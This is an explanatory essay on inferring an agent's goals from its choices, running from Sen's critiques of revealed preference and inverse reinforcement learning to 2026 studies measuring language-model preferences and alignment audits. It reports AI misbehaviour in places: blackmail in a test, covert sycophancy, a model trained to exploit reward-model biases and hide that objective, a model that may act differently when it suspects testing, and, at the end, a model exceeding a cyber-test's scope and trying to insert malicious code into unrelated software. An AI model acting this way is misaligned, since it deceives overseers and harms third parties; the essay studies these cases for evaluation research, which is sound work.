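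The weak axiom doesn't guarantee that the agent has a ranking. The pizza eater with circular preferences obeys it as long as we offer only two slices at a time, because no two of those menus share more than one option. If we offer all three, any choice breaks the axiom, since each slice has lost to another in a pair. But researchers can't observe choices from every menu, since even ten drinks make 1,013 menus of two or more. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) explain in *Supplement to Preferences* that deriving a ranking from fewer menus requires a stronger axiom, which also rules out circles like the pizza eater's.

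### The last apple and the invitation to tea

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. His examples are ordinary people who break the weak axiom of revealed preference for good reasons.

In one example, a guest at a party prefers apples to pears but thinks it rude to take the last apple. The fruit tray reaches him with several pears and one apple, so he takes a pear. If it had held a second apple, he would have taken an apple, and either one would have suited him. The axiom forbids this pair of choices because both trays offer him a pear and an apple, even though he likes apples better in both cases.

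In another example, someone would rather have tea with a slight acquaintance than stay at home, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine to the options reverses the person's choice between tea and staying at home, even though they don't take the cocaine.

This is menu dependence, where the ranking of two options changes with the other options on offer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that it can arise in two ways. In the first, the chooser learns something from the menu, as the guest learns about the host from the offer of cocaine. In an older example from Luce and Raiffa, a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The customer infers that the restaurant is good enough to be trusted with a steak. In the second, the chooser's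 rule refers to the menu itself. The guest learns nothing about the host from the fruit tray, but his rule against taking the last piece of fruit can't be stated without mentioning what else is on the tray.

Baccelli objects that the tea example depends on the order of the invitations. Someone who has already heard about the cocaine will probably turn down a later invitation to tea alone, and so stay at home both times. This objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the apple example, because the guest would leave a lone apple whichever tray came first.

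Testing an AI system by changing its options can give it information about its situation. For example, a language model given the option to disable its own monitoring might infer that it is being tested. If it then chose differently among the other options too, that would not show that its goal had changed.

An agent can also break the axiom because someone else is responding to its menu. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) gives an example with two players, here called Ann and Bob. Ann picks a column, Bob picks a row, and each cell shows Ann's payoff, then Bob's.

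| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 10 |
| Z | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column C never pays Ann more than B does, so Bob doesn't expect her to play it. That leaves Z as the only row that could pay him anything, and he picks it. Ann can follow this reasoning, so she plays A and gets 2. If B is removed, Bob's only possible payoff is the 10 he gets if he picks Y and Ann plays C. He picks Y, and Ann plays C and gets 1. She chose A over C when B was available, and C over A when it wasn't. Her goal in both games was to get the highest payoff she could. That goal predicts both moves, but no ranking of A, B and C does.

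### Acting against one's own goal

Sen had also questioned whether people's choices always serve their own goals. Peter and Schmid (2005), in their introduction to *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace this to his 1977 article *Rational Fools*, which distinguishes narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Suppose a woman gives money to a hungry stranger. If his hunger upsets her and giving makes her feel better, she acts from sympathy. If she gives because she thinks she ought to, whether or not she gains anything, she acts from commitment.

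The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Sen complains that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done, and describe what they actually choose. A person for whom these were all the same, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". The woman's gift shows what she chose and perhaps what she thinks is right, but an observer would be wrong to treat it as evidence about her welfare.

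In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen separated three assumptions that economists often run together:

- A person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and circumstances.
- Her only goal is her own welfare.
- All her choices are in pursuit of her own goals.

A father who suffers when his child does is an exception to the assumption about welfare, and a campaigner who ruins her health for a cause is an exception to the one about goals. We can still predict what both of them do from what they want. But Sen also rejected the assumption about choices. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he argues that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even unselfish ones, and that living in a society gives them reasons to consider other people's goals too. If he is right, we could know everything a person wants and still mispredict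 what she does.

Even sympathetic readers of Sen tend to reject this last claim. One can always say that a person who follows a rule has the goal of following it, but the kind of goal matters for prediction. Consider a coffee robot that has never pushed into the queue at the machine. If its goal is to minimize queue-jumping by all robots, it will push in once to stop two others from doing so, but if it follows the rule "don't push in", it will wait and let them. We could write the rule as a utility function by giving a low number to every history in which this particular robot pushes in, but we would have to know the rule first.

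Some AI agents already behave in ways we couldn't predict from their assigned goal. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave agents a task they could complete only by taking a forbidden shortcut, the agents usually didn't take it. We can't tell from this refusal alone whether they were following a rule or had some other goal that mattered more to them than the task.

### Putting the context into the options

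Defenders of the weak axiom can reply that Sen's description of the options leaves out a detail that matters to the guest. From one tray the guest can take the last apple or a pear, and from the other he can take one of two apples or a pear. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in requiring that a description of the options include "everything that matters to the agent". Taking the last apple and taking one of two are then different options, so the guest's choices no longer conflict.

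This reply can easily go too far. Suppose the whole menu is part of each option. Then "a pear from a tray with five pears and one apple" is a different option from "a pear from a tray with six pears and one apple". No option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that breaking the axiom is then logically impossible. The axiom therefore no longer predicts anything. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot had the same defect, because it treated every complete history as a separate outcome.

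Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a more limited redescription, which treats two choices of the same thing as different only when they differ in a feature that matters to the agent. For the guest, that feature could be whether the fruit is the last of its kind. If he has taken an apple from a tray with two apples and several pears, we can predict that he won't take a pear from a tray with six apples and two pears. If he does, he has broken the axiom even under the new description.

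They compare this with a proposal by Bossert and Suzumura to remove from the menu any options that social norms forbid, then apply the axiom to the rest. The proposal works for a guest who never breaks the norms, but people sometimes do. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would have left the last pear.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, model the reasons behind a choice. Their agent considers only some properties of the options and chooses the option whose properties it most prefers. The properties may concern the context, such as whether an option conforms to a social norm. The guest might care about whether a fruit is an apple and whether taking it is polite, with politeness coming first. Unlike a ranking of apples and pears, this predicts what he will do with fruit that nobody has offered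 him before. If a tray holds one plum and several pears, he will leave the plum because taking the only one would be impolite.

Dietrich and List also allow the properties an agent cares about to change with context, as when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing. This makes the framework more realistic, but we then need to explain when the properties change. If the guest may care about manners at one party and colour at the next, and we can't say why, we can again explain any series of choices but can't predict what the guest will choose.

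So redescribing the options lets us predict new choices only if we decide which features count and then use the same features on new menus. The choices can help us decide, since some lists of features will predict new choices better than others. But we have to propose the lists ourselves, using ideas about what the agent might be trying to do. Dasgupta and colleagues go further and argue that an outside observer can never have valid grounds for concluding, from observed choices, that an agent satisfies or violates the consistency axioms. That may be too strong as advice to a forecaster, who needs only a description that keeps predicting the agent's choices well.

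### Inferring a reward function

Computer scientists face the same problem when they try to infer a reward function from a policy or a sample of its behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning, a form of inverse planning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which they start with a reward function and look for a good policy.

Researchers try to recover the reward function because they expect it to apply in more environments than the policy does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function may only need to be extended to cover any new states. For example, if a new wall blocks the route to its charger, a robot that has learned only a list of turns will walk into the wall, while one that has learned to get to the charger can look for another way round.

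*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the first algorithms for inferring rewards from behavior. It also identified a problem it called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions fit any observed policy. One of them is always a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is optimal when all actions earn the same reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly. Ng and Russell exclude them by choosing a reward function that favors the observed policy over its alternatives by the largest possible margin. This is a sensible heuristic, but the researchers chose it without the data determining that choice.

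Cao, Cohen and Szpruch observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward function. They show how to resolve the problem for agents whose choices are partly random in a particular way. Randomness helps because how often an agent picks each option reveals how close the options are in value. If a robot always brings coffee, we learn only that it values coffee more than tea. But if it follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and brings coffee 73 per cent of the time, it values coffee more by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

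To work this out, we had to know β. If the robot's choices are twice as sensitive to differences in value, so that β = 2, the same percentages imply a difference of only 0.5. The goal we infer depends on the decision rule we assume, and we can't observe either.

### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about an agent's goal when we know nothing about its decision rule. They represent the decision rule as a function *p* that turns a reward function R into a policy. The observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly and has to find a pair (*p*, R) such that

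*p*(R) = π.

For any reward function, there is some decision rule that makes the equation true. Armstrong and Mindermann write out three pairs of a decision rule and a reward function that fit any policy π. In the table, R_π is a reward function that gives 1 to the action π takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The last column shows each pair for a robot that fetches coffee every morning.

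| Decision rule | Reward function | The coffee robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow π, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and fetches coffee by rote |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | At every moment, it wants to do exactly what it does |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | It dislikes everything it does and always does what it dislikes most |

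We would normally say instead that the robot wants people to have coffee and is fairly good at planning. But its behavior fits equally well with the opposite description, that it wants people to go without coffee and plans so perversely that it keeps delivering it.

We can't reject the odd explanations for being too complicated, because they are among the simplest that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a pair's decision rule to its reward function gives the policy, so a pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the table are close to this minimum, because we can build each one from the policy and a short instruction, such as "give 1 for whatever it does".

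A realistic account of a person, which pairs a decision rule with a reward, is probably more complex because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic decision rule would have to include the size of each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic account is more complex, but they prove that it and its opposite are about equally complex, since putting a minus sign in front of both the rule and the reward turns one into the other. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

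(All this assumes a reasonable programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the realistic pair could have the shortest program of all.)

Watching the agent in more environments can solve the problem if we know that the agent acts optimally, but otherwise it may not. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must already share such assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

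The result doesn't limit predictions about the present system, because all the pairs produce the same policy and so imply the same behavior in every situation. They imply different behavior if the decision rule changes. A better planner would make a robot that wants people to have coffee deliver it more reliably, but would make a robot that wants them to go without stop delivering it. Anyone who wants to predict how a more capable system with the same goal would behave, or to help the agent get what it wants, therefore has to choose between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy a helper adopts, we can't rule out a reward function under which that policy does at least half as badly as the worst possible one.

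They assume that the observer sees only behaviour, but an evaluator can also look inside an AI system and examine how it was trained. For example, the shortest program that reproduces all of a strong chess program's moves probably includes a search for checkmate. Even if we call this "following π by rote", the search is still there, and someone who examined the mechanism might find it.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

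We don't always need to know which reward function is the right one. If every candidate that fits the data recommends the same action, we can act on any of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test. Let *f*(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let *g*(R) be what we want to work out from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for this purpose if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

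*f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂) implies *g*(R₁) = *g*(R₂).

They then classify the changes to a reward function that leave each kind of data the same. Doubling every reward is a harmless example, since the best policy is still the best. Another is potential shaping, which gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*) and adds

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount rate. In effect, the robot receives a bonus for entering a room and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole run, everything cancels except −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. The robot can't change where it started, so its best policy stays the same, and this holds in every environment.

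Some changes to a reward function leave a robot's choices the same only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot can press a button, which opens the left door half the time and the right door half the time, or do nothing and receive 0. One reward function gives it 1 whichever door opens. Another gives it 10 for the left door and −8 for the right. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average under both, so the robot presses it either way, and we can't learn which reward function it has by watching it. Now suppose an engineer changes the button so that it always opens the right door. Pressing it is still worth 1 under the first reward function but is worth −8 under the second, so a robot with the first will press it and a robot with the second will do nothing.

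Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, and they prove that it can undermine almost any prediction about a new environment. For any reward function, and any choice of values for the actions whose effects differ in the new environment, another reward function assigns those values and is indistinguishable from the original in the old environment. The proof allows the reward to depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. It covers any data determined by the long-run value of each action, including everything the agent would do in the old environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the same result.

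This is a reason to doubt that a reward function carries over to new environments better than a policy does. Bellot and colleagues found that even if we know the medical AI's goal exactly, we can't predict its choices in a changed environment because we don't know its beliefs. In the button example, by contrast, we know the robot's beliefs and they are correct, but we can't predict its choice because several goals fit what we have seen.

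Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity by combining data from several environments. This helps only if the candidate reward functions lead to different choices in those environments. If we adjust the button to open the left door 60 per cent of the time, pressing it is worth 1 under one reward function and 2.8 under the other, so the robot presses it either way and we learn nothing. If the left door opens 40 per cent of the time, pressing is worth 1 or −0.8, so we can tell from the robot's choice which reward function it has. This calculation assumes that the robot maximises its expected reward. Real demonstrators rarely fit the decision rule that a learning algorithm assumes, and Skalse and colleagues leave that problem to later work.

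### The coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is the standard early example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable but pursues something its training didn't reward. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's rewards couldn't favour "get the coin" over "get to the end", and nobody watching the agent could have told which goal it had until the researchers moved the coin.

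Moving the coin separated those two goals but not all the others. The levels run from left to right, so "get to the end" and "keep going right" still lead to the same moves. To tell them apart, we would need a level that ends on the left.

It is also possible that the agent wanted the coin but was bad at getting it. Most observers dismiss this because an agent that can finish a level could surely have picked up a coin on the way. Their reasoning seems reasonable, but it relies on the kind of assumption about the agent's decision rule that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

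A modern language model's training examples can also fit more than one disposition, even though the model, unlike the small networks that learned only CoinRun, can understand a description of what its developers want. For example, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the blackmail test almost eliminated blackmail in that test but didn't stop the model from misbehaving in unfamiliar situations. Those training examples fit both "don't do harm" and "don't do harm in situations like this one."

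Kutasov and colleagues got better results from examples that showed an assistant's ethical reasoning as well as its choices than from examples that showed only the choices. This may be because the reasoning ruled out some of the narrower lessons that were consistent with the choices alone.

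## How well do preferences measured in language models predict their later choices?

Even if many goals fit a language model's past choices, a measured preference is useful for forecasting as long as it keeps predicting new choices. In 2026, several research teams tested this by comparing preferences measured in language models with other choices by the same models, from answers to another question of the same kind to decisions in a game lasting several rounds.

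### What models say and what they choose

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated preferences of 24 models with their revealed preferences. It used 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness, and protection and care, from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. For the stated ranking, the researchers asked each model which value in every possible pair should generally take priority. For the revealed ranking, they gave each model 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. For instance, if a model chose to report a lie rather than let it stand to save a life, that might count as a win for truthfulness over protection and care.

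They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. When the models had to pick a side in every question and every dilemma, agreement varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. The researchers then let the models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the questions about values, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. Very roughly, its stated ranking had put 57 per cent of the pairs of values in the same order as its choices did, and now put 75 per cent of them in the same order. (This conversion assumes that the scores behind both rankings follow a bell curve.)

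When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The ranking now depended on the few dilemmas in which these models still picked a side, and some small Mistral models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence about what the models value, and it doesn't establish that they act against their stated values. An agent at work can often ask the user or do nothing, and the forced choices behind the more favourable figure of 0.7 don't measure how often it would.

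Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions and telling it to decide the dilemmas by that ranking. This often reduced the agreement between the ranking and the model's choices, and did so for all the Claude models they tested. Sen's complaint that economists use a single ordering for too many purposes seems to apply here too.

Models also have trouble describing the trade-offs they make. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) reused the medical tasks in which they had asked models separately for a probability and a diagnosis. From the decisions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, they inferred the relative importance each model gave to avoiding missed cases, false alarms and deferrals. These inferred priorities described what the models did substantially better than the priorities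 the models reported. All the models also struggled to adopt different priorities when the prompt specified them.

### Tasks that models choose and then perform

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object to an earlier study's use of hypothetical dilemmas because nothing happens to the model as a result of its choice. In their own experiments, 20 models from ten providers had to choose one of two tasks and then do it.

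One experiment let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some tasks were tedious, like converting temperatures or writing Roman numerals, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same amount of output, the models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models, although among the nine models that didn't reason before answering, the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

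A second experiment had models choose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers wrote 20 by letting models write about anything they liked and then working out what questions would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every category of question that people had asked. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would pick such a question over one without this drawback about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. But the experiment shows only what models avoid when they can choose another question, which they can't do when a user asks a single awkward one.

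The models' tastes were similar enough that measuring one model helps to predict another. The median correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. It was lower, at around 0.5 to 0.6, in a third experiment with professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, and for a few pairs of models it was close to zero or slightly negative. Most models favoured scientific and technical work and avoided real estate. (To save money, the researchers cut off these tasks after 300 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the models had no way of knowing this when they chose.)

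Many choices also depended on which task came first. When two questions were equally attractive, six of the 20 models in the question experiment would pick the one in the favoured position at least 76 per cent of the time. The researchers estimate this effect and subtract it, which makes sense for measuring preferences, but a forecast of what a model will pick from an actual list has to include it.

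The models' choices were less consistent when they had free time. When they could write about anything, a labelling model classed 84 per cent of their 400 essays as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. When they also had tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. These activities would have been hard to predict from the essays.

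### Installing a preference and finding it again

A fair test of any measuring method is whether it can find a preference that researchers have put there themselves. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, carried out such a test with choices between two investment portfolios. The prompt gives each portfolio's expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how much the return varies, and the model answers with a single token, A or B. They assume that the model values a portfolio at

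V = μ − λ(σ² + μ²)

where λ is its aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, and the other returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. The safer one is worth 6 − 436λ and the riskier one 12 − 1,369λ, so the model should pick the safer one if λ is above 6/933, or about 0.0064.

Single-token answers remove part of the uncertainty about the decision rule. A language model gives every possible token a raw score, and the Boltzmann formula turns these scores into probabilities, using a temperature that the researchers set. We therefore know exactly how the scores become choices, whereas with people we have to guess how closely choices follow values. For models with public weights, we can also read the scores directly. We still have to assume that the scores measure how much the model values each portfolio.

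All 12 models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk-averse, but to different degrees. The lowest estimate of λ was 0.0031, for Qwen 3 8B, and the highest was 0.0114, for Ministral 3 8B. So Qwen should take the riskier portfolio in the example and Ministral the safer one.

They then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if λ were 0.0001 and 0.0045. From the models' choices on menus not seen in training, they estimated λ at 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper reports that both targets fall within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but according to its own standard errors both fall just outside. This hardly matters in practice, because errors this small would change only choices between almost equally attractive portfolios.

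This is the best match between a known preference and later choices in any of these studies. The conditions were ideal because training directly adjusted the scores that the researchers later measured, and the new menus differed from the old ones only in their numbers. The result shows that a utility function can predict a model's choices very well within one narrow kind of decision, but the same model might not be equally cautious when helping a family with its savings.

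Even small changes in format affected some of the models that hadn't received this training. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the sentences in the prompt with a compact table, the estimate for the original Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015. Those two figures imply opposite choices in the example above. The estimates for Gemma 4 31B varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050 across three wordings.

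But Gemma 4 was the most sensitive to irrelevant options. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, which shouldn't affect how a model compares those two. Gemma's average score corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other, compared with a change of about 17 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding an irrelevant option rarely reverses a clear preference, but it can change the choice when a model only slightly prefers one portfolio.

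The order of the options also matters mostly when the choice is close. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to the seven models with public weights and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in every respect. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons where the model had to weigh return against risk, and in 42 per cent where the formula valued both portfolios equally.

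### From questionnaires to games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether preferences measured in one kind of decision carry over to another. They first gave three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) 15 sets of choice tasks, most of which economists had already used with people. In some, the model divides money between itself and someone else, and in others it weighs money against environmental benefits.

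The same models then played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner, whose strategy the prompt disclosed. In the public goods game, each contribution costs the contributor money but increases the total that the two players earn. In the collective-risk game, both may lose part of their money if they contribute too little between them. In the common-pool game, they harvest a shared resource that can collapse. Every game also has an environmental outcome, so the researchers could describe the questionnaires and the games with one utility function:

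U = *m*[(1 − *a*)X + *a*Y] − *q*|X − Y| + *v*E

X is the model's own money, Y the partner's money and E the environmental outcome. The weights *m*, *q* and *v* measure how much money, equality and the environment matter, and *a* is the share of the concern for money that applies to the partner's money.

According to the questionnaires, all three models gave the other person's money roughly as much weight as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, *a*, the weight on the other person's money, was close to zero for every model, and the weight on the environment was much lower. Predictions based on the questionnaires would have greatly overstated how generously the models played.

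Differences like this can result from mistakes about how the model decides. Suppose each unit that a player contributes in the public goods game returns 0.5 units to that player and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies whatever the player did in the previous round. Contributing a unit loses the player 0.5 in the current round, so a player who considers only that round contributes only if it puts more than about 38 per cent of its concern for money on the partner. A selfish player who plans ahead also contributes, because the partner's copied contribution will return 0.8. An observer who wrongly assumes that all players consider only the current round will therefore conclude that this selfish player is generous.

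Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the models' preferences together with their decision rules, allowing for short-sightedness, discounting of later rounds, inconsistent choices, a habit of repeating the last move and occasional random slips. They also analyzed the final round separately, because planning ahead brings no benefit there and the selfish planner in the example would stop contributing. Even in that round, the models earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference.

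Written instructions predicted the models' choices better than the questionnaires did, but they were a guide only to broad priorities. The researchers wrote 24 personas with different values, 23 of them with exact target weights. The weights inferred from play correlated with the targets at 0.87 to 0.92. For personas meant to value only their own money or only the partner's, the inferred *a* averaged 0.05 and 0.93. But personas meant to give money a weight of a third or a half ended up with nearly the same average weight, 0.47 and 0.48. A persona meant to value only the environment gave it a weight of 0.98 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

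A model of preferences and decision-making fitted to one game also helped predict play in another. In most cases it predicted the right action at least as often as a forecast that used the persona's intended values and assumed perfect planning. This is encouraging, because the model was fitted only to play in another game and didn't need the instructions. But all three games used the same kinds of outcome, each was described in only one way, and the partners followed rules that the players knew. We don't yet know whether the predictions would stay accurate with different wording or an unfamiliar partner.

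### The same goal in altered mazes

In maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues assigned a model a goal in its prompt and tested when that goal stopped predicting what the model did. The model did about as well as before when the researchers rotated or mirrored the mazes, or swapped the start and goal squares, so an observer could rely on the goal in a maze that only looked different. The goal predicted the model's moves less reliably in harder mazes. The share of moves that led towards the goal by a shortest route fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent with no internal walls to 67 per cent with the most.

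A useless key had attracted the model in an earlier maze, and it also affected which route the model took. The researchers built a maze with two equally short routes and put a key on one of them, although there was no door to open. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, while an agent indifferent to keys would have done so in about half. The assigned goal gives no reason to prefer either route, so even a slight attraction to something else can determine which one the model takes.

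Reading the model's beliefs from its activations didn't make its moves easier to predict overall. About 82 per cent of its moves were optimal on the map the probes reconstructed, compared with about 87 per cent on the true map. The reconstructed map explained some of the model's mistakes, but it also made some correct moves look like mistakes. The researchers suspect this happens because they reduced an imprecise reconstruction to single exact positions for the model and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions improved the match, but it also makes any given move more likely to count as optimal.

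They also tried to read the model's plans from its activations. Their best decoder identified the next move 42 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the next five moves exactly right in only 7 per cent of cases, which is still far better than the roughly 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

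### Why some preferences carry over and others don't

Much of the difference between these results comes from how similar the later choice was to the measurement. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) showed this within a single study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. These functions predicted 94 per cent of the choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

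The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical incidents for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking. Three language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered. The judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

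The models could write better, since judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time when the prompt stressed how much good work mattered. Offering a preferred outcome was no more effective than offering none, which counts against the idea that the models tried equally hard in both cases because even a low-ranked outcome, such as saving lives somewhere else, is worth working for. The models may also have ignored the sponsor because they knew it was fictional, although their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful. The simplest explanation is that the choices between outcomes measured something that affects other such choices but not effort. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that study, models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on the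 quality of their work.

Buchanan and Foster measured what a model picks in a single token, but many models now reason at length before they act, and reasoning can also change what they choose. When four of the models explained their thinking first, the estimate of λ for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, again enough to reverse its choice in the portfolio example. The estimate also fell for Ministral 3 8B but rose for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B, so we can't apply a standard correction. The effect of the options' order became stronger in all four models. In the belief-action gap experiment, too, changing a model's reasoning often changed its move.

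If researchers are wrong about how a model makes decisions, they can infer a preference it doesn't have. For example, if they always listed the safer portfolio first, a model that tended to pick the first option would look risk-averse. This apparent preference would predict the model's choices well until someone reversed the order. Buchanan and Foster avoided this problem by presenting every pair in both orders, but mistakes about less visible things, such as how far ahead the model plans, are harder to avoid.

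Forecasts have so far been most accurate when researchers have already measured the same kind of choice, in the same format, and the options differ clearly. Measured preferences give a useful but rougher forecast in a new game with familiar kinds of outcome. They have so far predicted almost nothing about how hard a model will work. Even 94 per cent accuracy is far too low to support a claim that a model will never do something, since it leaves about 56 wrong predictions in every thousand choices.

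## What can an alignment evaluation conclude from an identified goal?

In the clearest example of an identified goal predicting behaviour beyond what a system was trained to do, researchers had put the goal into the model themselves.

### An audit with a known answer

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to keep its objective secret. The model also exploited the other five, which the documents described but which it had not been trained to exploit.

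A person with only a list of the 47 trained habits would not have predicted this. The habits look unrelated, and adding chocolate to recipes does not indicate what the model will do when it writes code. Someone who knew the objective could have predicted the other five habits, but only if they also knew what was in the model's training documents. If the documents had described a preference for garlic, a model with the same objective would have added garlic to recipes instead.

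The five extra biases also fit a rival explanation, that the model had picked up a general habit of doing whatever those documents described. An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by telling the model that developers have corrected the chocolate bias. A model whose goal is high scores should then leave the chocolate out, while one with the habit would probably keep adding it.

Marks and colleagues also ran a blind audit, in which four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why, without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried prompts designed to get around the model's secrecy, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team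 could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

Audits like this one help evaluators decide how much they can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose auditors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that they never report one that isn't there. If their methods detect 75 per cent of hidden objectives, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.025/0.925, or about 3 per cent. If their methods detect only 10 per cent, finding nothing barely changes the estimate, and the chance is still about 9 per cent. Four teams are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and a rate measured on planted objectives may not apply to goals that arise by accident.

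Planting a goal in a model doesn't guarantee that the model has it, either. The Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses training known beliefs into a model in the hope of avoiding uncertainty about what it believes. Such training sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible, and the paper concludes that someone still has to check whether the model holds the belief, using the same methods as for any other model. In the audit, the five extra biases served as this kind of check on the objective.

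### An audit without one

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to explain misconduct that nobody had planted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had been testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by people unconnected to the test.

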